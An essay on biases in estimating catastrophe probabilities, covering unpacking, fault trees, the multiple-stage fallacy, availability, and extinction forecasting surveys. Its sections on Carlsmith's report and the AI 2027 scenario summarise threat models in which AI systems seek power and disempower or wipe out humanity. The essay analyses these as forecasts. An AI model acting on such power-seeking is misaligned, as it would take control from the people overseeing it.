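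P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

"Death by accident" and "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually judge the longer description to have more support. Suppose they give "accident" a support of 3 and "natural causes" a support of 7. Accidents then have 3 of the 10 units of support, so their judged probability is 30%. If the longer description raises the support for accidents to 5, their judged probability rises to 5/12, or about 42%, without any new evidence about how people die. Listing specific natural causes would lower it again. Experiments confirmed both effects, and also that people's probabilities for two complementary possibilities add up to about 100%, while the probabilities they give separately to three or more exclusive possibilities tend to add up to more than 100%.

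Someone who gives separate probabilities to extinction by nuclear war, engineered virus, hostile machines and ten other causes is likely to reach a higher total than someone who estimates the probability of extinction as a whole. Listing the ways humanity might survive should have the opposite effect, though few people make such a list. The higher total may be the better estimate, since a list can remind people of real dangers they had overlooked. But the two estimates concern the same event and rest on the same evidence, so they can't both be right.

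The opposite danger is that a list leaves things out. Engineers who assess a new hazard, such as nuclear waste buried in a salt mine, often have no accident record, so they draw a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people notice what such a diagram omits, using one for a car that won't start. They asked students to estimate how many of every hundred failures were due to each branch. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. Another version omitted the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief.

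Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that students who saw the full tree put 39% of failures under the three branches missing from the shorter one, and 7.8% under "other". Students with the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47% under "other", but they put only 14% there. They spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see, raising the battery's share from 26% to 43%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did little better, putting 21.5% under "other" when the right figure, judging by colleagues who saw a full tree, was 44%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who know more about a subject show less of this bias, but still show some.

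According to *Fault Trees*, people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches, but adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. So a longer list of catastrophes can raise the total probability people assign without any new evidence, but how much it does so probably depends on how the compiler divides the list.

The neglect of missing branches was much larger. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason at all. A reader who sees four catastrophes and a line for "anything else" will probably assign that line too little probability, and may also underestimate the total. This matters most for speculative catastrophes, because nobody can check the list against a record of past cases.

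### Multiplying the steps

People also divide a catastrophe into steps that must all happen. The probability of the whole chain is then

P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The estimated probability of a chain of steps is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Seven steps at 80% each give 21%, while seven at 95% each give 70%, more than three times as much. Yet most people would call a step "very likely" in either case, and few could say with much confidence which figure better described their opinion.

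In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied that Trump had at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

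The chain rule requires the probability of each stage given that Trump has passed all the earlier ones. A candidate who survives four stages has probably turned out stronger than expected, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than it looked at the start. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and given the last two a combined 75%, his estimate would have been 4.7% instead of 1.6%. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low estimate may still have been reasonable in August, because the nomination surprised many people.

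In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky treats Silver's argument as an example of a general error. People list the stages leading to some outcome, multiply their probabilities and get a small number, often because they haven't imagined a world where the earlier stages have already happened. They also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Ten stages at 70% each give less than 3%, so anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. People also treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it.

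The nuclear reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, all five would fail once in ten billion times. But the cables that controlled them ran close together, and Slovic and colleagues report that a single fire damaged all five systems. Given that the fire had knocked out the first system, the chance of losing the second was far higher than 1 in 100.

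Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman had multiplied together the probabilities of the steps needed. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before building the model how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. He thinks the method is good because it makes forecasters think about each step and helps counter the habit of expecting plans to go smoothly.

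Kaufman has a strong case. The multiplication rule can't be a fallacy, and someone who refuses to use it has to estimate the probability of the whole chain by intuition, which is when a well-told story is most likely to mislead. People who criticise long chains are often right, too. If seven things must all happen, the outcome is improbable unless nearly every one of them is close to certain. The safest form of the criticism doesn't need multiplication. A chain can't be more probable than its least probable necessary step, so if one step has a probability of 5%, the whole chain has a probability of at most 5%, however closely the steps depend on one another.

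The same trick works in reverse, as the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Slightly overrating each of many separate routes to an event makes the event look likely. Rounding up every entry on a long list of catastrophes has the same effect. Forecasters can check for both tricks by breaking down the opposite outcome in the same way. A forecaster who finds seven steps to disaster at 80% each, and seven steps to safety at 80% each, has given 21% to each outcome and left 58% unexplained.

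### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind about a speculative catastrophe is in Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and understand how power works in the world. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true.

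| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
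| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%. He conditioned each premise on the ones before it, so he didn't make Silver's mistake in any obvious way, though it is hard to know whether anyone can fully imagine a world where four alarming things have already happened. The figure covers only one route to catastrophe, leaving out the deliberate misuse of AI and anything that happens after 2070.

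Small disagreements about the premises can change the final probability a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives about 12%, and lowering each by the same amount gives about 2%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Expecting the technology sooner couldn't explain that rise by itself, because even setting the first premise to 100% would raise the original product only to 8%. If he was still using the same chain, he must have raised his probability for at least one of the other premises.

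Dividing the argument into premises is useful even for someone who rejects every number in it. Two people who disagree about the overall probability can find out whether they disagree about how hard such systems are to control or about whether a trillion dollars of damage would frighten governments into stopping them, which they couldn't learn from a single figure.

### AI 2027

A narrative scenario has much more detail than Carlsmith's chain and usually no probabilities. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. In one ending, "race", the systems wipe out humanity, and in the other, "slowdown", people keep control.

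The authors called AI 2027 their best guess, but also only one of many possible futures. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, not recommending anything. In November 2025 they added that they didn't know when AI would match human abilities in general. When they published, 2027 was their most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Readers who took the title as a forecast of the date would have missed that someone can give 2027 a probability of 15%, and every other year less, and still think AI probably won't reach that level in 2027.

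By the conjunction rule, the whole scenario had a tiny probability from the start. Taken strictly, it is already false, because it has the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, rising to 85% by mid-2025, and the actual figure was 74.5%. The scenario can still have value because it stands for a large group of similar futures, and its authors claim that the truth will lie somewhere in that group. The conjunction rule doesn't count against that claim, but it does mean that we need to know how far a future can differ from the scenario and still belong to the group.

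In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared its own scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Overall, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. The organisation judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule, though it admitted that one was easy because it was already true when the scenario was published. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now estimates the lead at two months at most.

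The authors graded their own predictions, and some of the results depend on how they did it. Averaging over the 15 predictions would have given 75%, but nearly half of those concerned computing power, so the authors averaged over categories instead. Progress on the length of programming task that AI systems can complete was 1.04 times as fast as in their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they originally published, which contained an error. They disclosed all of this, and few forecasters publish predictions definite enough to grade.

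Their expected dates have moved considerably since. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its rapid final phase would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected it slightly later because growth in computing power and staff would slow. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model had impressed him, so he cut the length of task such an AI would have to manage from three years of human work to one. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described not knowing how long that task had to be as a huge weakness of the earlier method.

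In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They relied on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any speed between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one.

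Critics doubt that such measurements support the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He says the length of real research tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that the predicted dates should move closer, but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility.

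All of this concerns the speed of progress, the part of the story that people can check. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can yet grade the scenario's claims about whether AI systems will share their makers' aims. Both of the scenario's endings follow from the same events in 2025, so a correct prediction about that year is equally good evidence for the ending where humanity dies out and the one where it survives.

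## How availability and vividness bias judgements of catastrophe

A scenario like *AI 2027* can change what its readers expect even if they know that events won't follow it exactly. It gives them something definite to picture, and people often judge how likely an event is by how easily an example or story of it comes to mind, a habit psychologists call availability. Vividness is the emotional and sensory force of an image or story. A burning airliner is both vivid and easy to recall, so it is hard to say which makes someone overestimate the danger of flying. But something can have one quality without the other. Words that begin with K come to mind easily without stirring any feelings, and a gruesome disease can horrify someone who can't recall a single case of it.

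Availability and vividness may cause different mistakes. Availability distorts people's estimates of how often things happen. Vividness may also distort these estimates by making things memorable, but it may change how much people will pay to avoid a danger without changing how likely they think it is.

### Ease of recall

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people thought most of them were more common in first place. The median estimate for each letter was that it comes first twice as often as third. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place. In other versions of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

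Availability may not be the whole explanation. Tversky and Kahneman picked these letters because they are exceptions. By the count they used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first. Someone with a vague sense that consonants tend to start words would have got all five wrong without trying to recall any words.

Their experiment with names doesn't have this problem. People listened to a recording of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to famous people of one sex, and the other 20 to less famous people of the opposite sex. In some recordings the famous names were women's, and in others they were men's. Of the 99 who then judged whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

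People could have been relying on how many names they remembered or on how easily they remembered them. Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two by asking some people to recall six occasions when they had behaved assertively, which is fairly easy, and others to recall twelve, which is hard. The people who recalled twelve had more evidence of their own assertiveness, yet they rated themselves as less assertive. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that such occasions were rare. If judgements of catastrophe work the same way, people who have to list a dozen ways for the world to end may think the end less likely once they start to run out of ideas. That would be the opposite of unpacking, where a list supplied by somebody else makes an outcome seem more likely. But judging one's own assertiveness is very different from judging the probability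 of extinction, so the result may not carry over.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine watching either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford win. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

Tversky and Kahneman think people judge wars and other seemingly unique events in much this way. When the past doesn't seem relevant, people try to make up a story that leads from the present to the event. They think the event probable if they find a compelling story, and very unlikely or impossible if they can't find a reasonable one. The stories are usually simple, with few things changing at once, and having a compelling one makes it hard to think of others. Tversky and Kahneman offered this account as speculation. They remarked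 that many readers must have come out of a film about an accidental nuclear war thinking such a war more likely, but they didn't test whether this was so.

They also suggested that people dwell on outcomes that would be extremely good or extremely bad, such as winning a sweepstake or dying in a plane crash. Dwelling on an outcome makes it more available, and so seem more likely. If that is right, the size of a harm affects people's estimates of its probability. Anyone who then multiplies that probability by the size of the harm to get an expected value partly counts the size twice.

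### Causes of death

The best-known evidence that availability distorts people's view of danger comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. For each of 106 pairs of causes of death, they asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, which cause killed more Americans and how many times more. The participants usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some remarkable errors.

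| More common cause | Less common cause | True ratio | Students correct | League members correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Homicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| Asthma | Tornado | 21 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | 37% | 45% |

On average, the students thought that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Across the whole list, people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also seemed to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes and asthma. Newspapers had a similar slant, reporting homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides even though suicides were more common. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that this coverage had misled people.

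The original American researchers never statistically tested the difference between dramatic and quiet causes of death. Pachur (2024) did so in *The perception of dramatic risks*, and looked for studies that had repeated their work. He found two, one German and one Swiss, that measured both media coverage and people's estimates for the same causes. Across the three studies, the media clearly gave dramatic deaths more than their share of coverage. But people's estimates had the same slant only in the original American data, and the evidence there was moderate. When Pachur combined the three studies, the data were about seven times as likely if people's estimates had no such slant as if they had one. Most of the other studies he found, which measured only people's estimates, also showed no slant.

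People's estimates were closely related to how many cases they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. They seem to judge by remembered cases, as Tversky and Kahneman said, but apparently discount cases they know only from the media. The three studies were small, with 74, 45 and 85 participants, and because Pachur compared the ranking of the causes, he could have missed smaller distortions. He also points out that the media may still affect how worried people are. Even so, the claim that news coverage makes people overestimate dramatic deaths has much weaker support than its fame suggests.

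Pachur's data are mildly reassuring about everyday risks, but we can't easily extend them to speculative catastrophes. Someone judging how many people die of asthma can ignore the news and think of people they know. Nobody knows anyone who died in an extinction, so the only examples come from films, novels and articles. Pachur's data don't show whether people would rely on those examples because they have no others, or recognise that fiction is no guide to frequency.

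People may overestimate rare causes of death because they don't know the figures, not because those deaths are dramatic. Someone with little idea how many people die of botulism or stroke will probably give two figures that are closer together than the true ones. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, ignorance alone could make people's estimates far too high.

### Dread and small probabilities

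Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people what they would pay for life insurance on a flight to London. Each person priced only one policy. On average, people offered $14.12 for a policy that covered death from terrorism and $12.03 for one that covered death from any cause. The second policy also covers terrorism, so it can't be worth less. The result has at least two explanations. The word "terrorism" may bring to mind a way of dying that "any cause" doesn't, which would be an effect of availability. Or people may find terrorism more frightening and pay more to relieve that fear.

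Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, came closer to isolating the effect of emotion. They asked students how much they would pay to avoid some chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance, which is roughly in proportion. Other students said how much they would pay to avoid some chance of a short, painful electric shock, and their median answers were $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. They would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely. They seem to have cared much more about whether a shock was possible than about how probable it was.

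In a companion experiment, 70% of students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when they were certain to get whichever they chose. When they had only a 1% chance of getting it, 65% preferred the kiss. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment with several thousand people as part of *Many Labs 2*, a project that tested 28 published findings, and did not get the same result. They didn't repeat the experiment with shocks, but their result is a reason to be less confident in that one too.

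In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) named the general tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be, and give little weight to how likely it is, when the outcome arouses strong emotions. He was thinking of terrorism and pollution, and worried that governments would spend too much on whatever frightened the public most. Unlike availability, probability neglect doesn't require a mistaken belief about the probability, and the students had been told that their chance of a shock was 1%. Better estimates therefore do little to correct probability neglect, although they help people who have misjudged a probability.

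Critics sometimes accuse people who worry about unlikely catastrophes of probability neglect. The charge is unfair if those people have multiplied the harm by its small probability and found that the product is still large. We can check by asking whether they would care less if the probability were a thousand times smaller. If not, they may well be neglecting it.

Fear also spreads from person to person. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how this process reinforces itself. A few people voice alarm about a danger, and journalists report it. The reports make the danger easier to call to mind, so more people find it plausible and say so, which leads to more reports. Some people take others' alarm as evidence, and some join in because they don't want to look callous. Activists who understand the process can start it deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein's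 examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside a chemical dump, where they think the alarm went far beyond the evidence that anyone's health had suffered.

The argument over recombinant DNA in the 1970s is closer to speculative catastrophe. Biologists had begun to splice genes from one organism into another, and scientists themselves raised the possible dangers. At first people praised them. Then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The public eventually turned on the scientists who had called for caution.

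If people have mostly taken their fear from one another, a million frightened people are not much better evidence than the first few. The same is true of calm, since each person can take the others' silence about a danger as a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

### Dangers that nobody remembers

Availability can also make people underestimate a catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied how people on flood plains deal with the risk of flooding and found them to be "prisoners of their experience". The floods they had recently lived through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. People who judge by memory will underrate anything worse than what they remember, including human extinction. Bostrom similarly says that we may find it hard to take existential risks seriously because we have never witnessed such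 a disaster.

Availability therefore doesn't predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate the probability of a speculative catastrophe. The same person may overestimate it one day because the question reminds them of a film, and underestimate it another day because they search their memory for a precedent and find none.

People may also underrate dangers that grow quickly. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median guess was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and the median guess was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. People apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. Someone who judged a new epidemic the same way, from its first few weeks, would expect far too few cases. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list this trouble with exponential growth, along with the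 wish to avoid thinking about death, among the reasons why warnings of extinction from AI don't move people.

Fiction gives people examples of disasters they have never experienced, but only of certain kinds. Bostrom supposes that films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic. If so, people will overestimate the probability of whatever makes a good story. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without being replaced. Such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes beating back an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining to watch. To correct for this good-story bias, he would give dull catastrophes more credence and exciting ones less.

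Bostrom thinks that correcting for the influence of fiction might well raise our estimate of the total probability of existential catastrophe. That makes sense if stories teach people that humanity usually gets a warning and wins in the end. Someone can think too much about robot armies and still be too confident that humanity will survive. But Bostrom gives no data on how much fiction shapes people's expectations of the future. He also warns that even firm evidence about how people misjudge risks to themselves might not apply to existential risks.

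People's concern also does not rise in proportion to the number of victims. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, describes a study that asked three groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups told of 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds would pay about $80, $78 and $88 respectively. One explanation is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and answer according to how that image makes them feel. Another is that they name whatever sum seems decent for an environmental cause. If so, they might still favour the project that saves more birds when choosing which of two to fund.

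Yudkowsky also reports a survey about drinking water in which the risk of death rose about 600-fold but the amount people would pay to remove it only quadrupled. He doubts that anyone feels much more strongly about the deaths of billions than about the deaths of thousands. He adds that extinction seems to put some people in a different frame of mind, in which those who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

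People's feelings about a catastrophe don't seem to follow its probability or its number of victims very closely. They may react strongly to a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, yet feel little about a 5% chance even though eight billion people would die.

### Films and headlines about the end of the world

Most of this evidence concerns letters, insurance and everyday deaths, so applying it to extinction means extrapolating. A few studies have examined how stories about a catastrophe affect people's views of that catastrophe.

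On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear war. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) put the audience at over 80 million. For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They concluded that the film and the surrounding controversy substantially affected many of the views people held, including how probable they thought nuclear war was. After the broadcast, people thought they were less likely to survive such a war, had less desire to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. Even so, they were more inclined to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

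Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the film's publicity, which fits the idea of an availability cascade. But by then the whole country had heard about the film, so they had no unaffected group for comparison, and other news could have changed people's minds. Three days after the broadcast, for instance, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

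Experiments can solve this problem by randomly assigning what people read. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments online in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The alarming headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points but was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

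These people may not have come to think a catastrophe more probable. The question about capability asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and someone can think AI capable of causing harm without expecting it to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this ambiguity, and in the later experiments they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. They report an effect on views of existential risk only for capability, with no increase in its rated likelihood. So their results are good evidence that a handful of headlines can make AI seem slightly more dangerous, but not that headlines inflate people's estimates of the probability of extinction. People who have spent years reading such stories may react differently.

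Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as critics often claim, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, the alarming headlines seemed to lower the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the larger third experiment did not confirm this. In every group in the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

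They also rated the impact that existential outcomes would have about the same as the impact of the immediate harms. Taken literally, they thought the end of humanity would matter about as much as biased software and lost jobs. That looks like the insensitivity to numbers found with the birds. The rating scale must be partly responsible, because someone who rates job losses eight out of ten can rate extinction only two points higher, but on average people didn't use even those two points.

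In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that films have made people worry too much about machines. They call hostile AI a charismatic threat, and their main example is Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", and fear that worrying about Skynet leaves people too little worry for climate change. The experiments don't support the idea that one worry simply displaces another, at least where both are about AI. Agar and Vilaça also don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate it is hard to see how they could know that people worry about it too much.

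Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, say that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public mobilisation over AI. Such warnings should have been more effective if dramatic stories easily captured people's attention. Concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is evidence about what moves people, not what they think probable, and an organisation that wants to mobilise the public has its own reasons for choosing a message. But it suggests that a threat to people's everyday lives may matter more to them than a spectacular threat to everyone.

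### Explaining a belief and refuting it

People who reject a risk often explain why others believe in it. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a critical *Washington Post* article that traced the idea of existential risk from AI to thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture, and quoted people who thought it sounded more like religion than research. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the more careful point that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain "wonderful stories", which make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. That is true, but the appeal of the stories isn't evidence that the greatest risk lies elsewhere either.

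Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a probability of 2%, then learns that many people fear it. They think such fear is three times as likely if the danger is serious, so they raise their estimate to about 6%. Later they find out that the fear came entirely from a film, which would have frightened people just as much if there were no danger. The fear is then no evidence of danger, so they should go back to 2%. They have no reason to go lower, because the film isn't evidence against the danger either.

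Agar and Vilaça distinguish changes in worry that come from new evidence from changes that come from anything else. Their example of the second kind is a film about climate change with good actors and no new facts. If people worried too little before they saw it, the film could bring their worry closer to what the evidence warrants.

Showing that a belief has an unreliable source weakens it more when the believer has no other grounds for it. Suppose someone says 10% only because they can easily picture the disaster. If we show that disasters are easy to picture whether or not they are likely, that person no longer has a reason to say 10%, but has no new reason to say 0.1% either. Tversky and Kahneman hoped that knowing how people reach their judgements could at least tell us whether those judgements are too high or too low. For an unprecedented catastrophe, though, stories about it probably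 raise people's estimates and the lack of precedent probably lowers them, and we don't know which effect is larger.

If belief in a catastrophe rests on an argument, such as Carlsmith's six premises, a critic has to find a flaw in a premise or a step. Believers have to do the same with their critics' arguments. Even if people dismiss the danger because they can't bear to think about death, or because nothing like it has happened to them, the danger may still be very small.

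## How far stated probabilities of catastrophe can be trusted

Most published probabilities of human extinction come from asking people what they think. Researchers have asked specialists, people with a record of good forecasts, and the general public. The answers differ enormously, sometimes even within a single group, so we need to judge how far to trust them.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

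From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead. The experts came from fields relevant to existential risk, such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

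Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that no one could collect a bet or a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so most of the prize money rewarded persuading other participants, predicting smaller events on the way to extinction (such as a limited nuclear exchange), and guessing what other people would say. These prizes gave people a reason to take the exercise seriously, but none directly rewarded a good estimate of the chance of extinction.

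The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it give these median forecasts. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
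| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. As a ratio, they were furthest apart on engineered diseases, where the experts' median for extinction was about 1% and the superforecasters' about 0.01%, a hundredfold difference. The difference was about eightfold for AI and sevenfold for nuclear war. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and disease, so part of the disagreement may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general rather than from anything they know about AI.

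Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been updating on evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions so distant that they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

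Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations for the result. Feedback on a forecast could take more than a week to arrive, and one forecaster had forgotten their reasoning by then. Most team members were identified only by anonymous usernames, and 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Many experts had presumably also heard the main arguments before, and arguments they had already taken into account gave them no reason to change their forecasts. So the result doesn't prove that anyone was stubborn, but it does mean that we can't treat either median as the view people reach once they have absorbed what the other side knows.

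The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people it chose because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical one. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters.

Neither group in the tournament was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement unusually concerned with extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that an expert who agrees to spend months debating extinction risk with strangers is probably more open to odd ideas than most experts. The experts' 6% may well be higher than the figure their colleagues would have given.

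### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". This time the medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. The median for extinction was 750,000 times lower than the earlier 5%.

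The follow-up changed both the answer format, from percentages to odds of 1 in X, and the examples people saw, so we can't tell which change mattered more. Asking for percentages encourages people to give whole numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning deaths encourages very large values of X. One reader of the announcement proposed separating the two effects by showing some people rare events written as percentages and others common events written as odds.

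The lower answers aren't obviously better. If a typical mammal species faces an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, an answer of 1 in 15 million implies that humanity is more than a thousand times safer, even with nuclear weapons. Few of the graduates can have meant this. They probably meant that extinction was possible but unlikely, and chose a number that sounded right on the scale they were given. Answers vary a good deal even on one scale. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports an earlier American survey in which the median for extinction by AI was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

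It is unclear whether experts would do the same. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the effect to be smaller for people who already had considered views. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter. The reply is fair, because a thousandfold drop would turn the experts' 3% for AI into 1 in 33,000. Ezra Karger, who led the research, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

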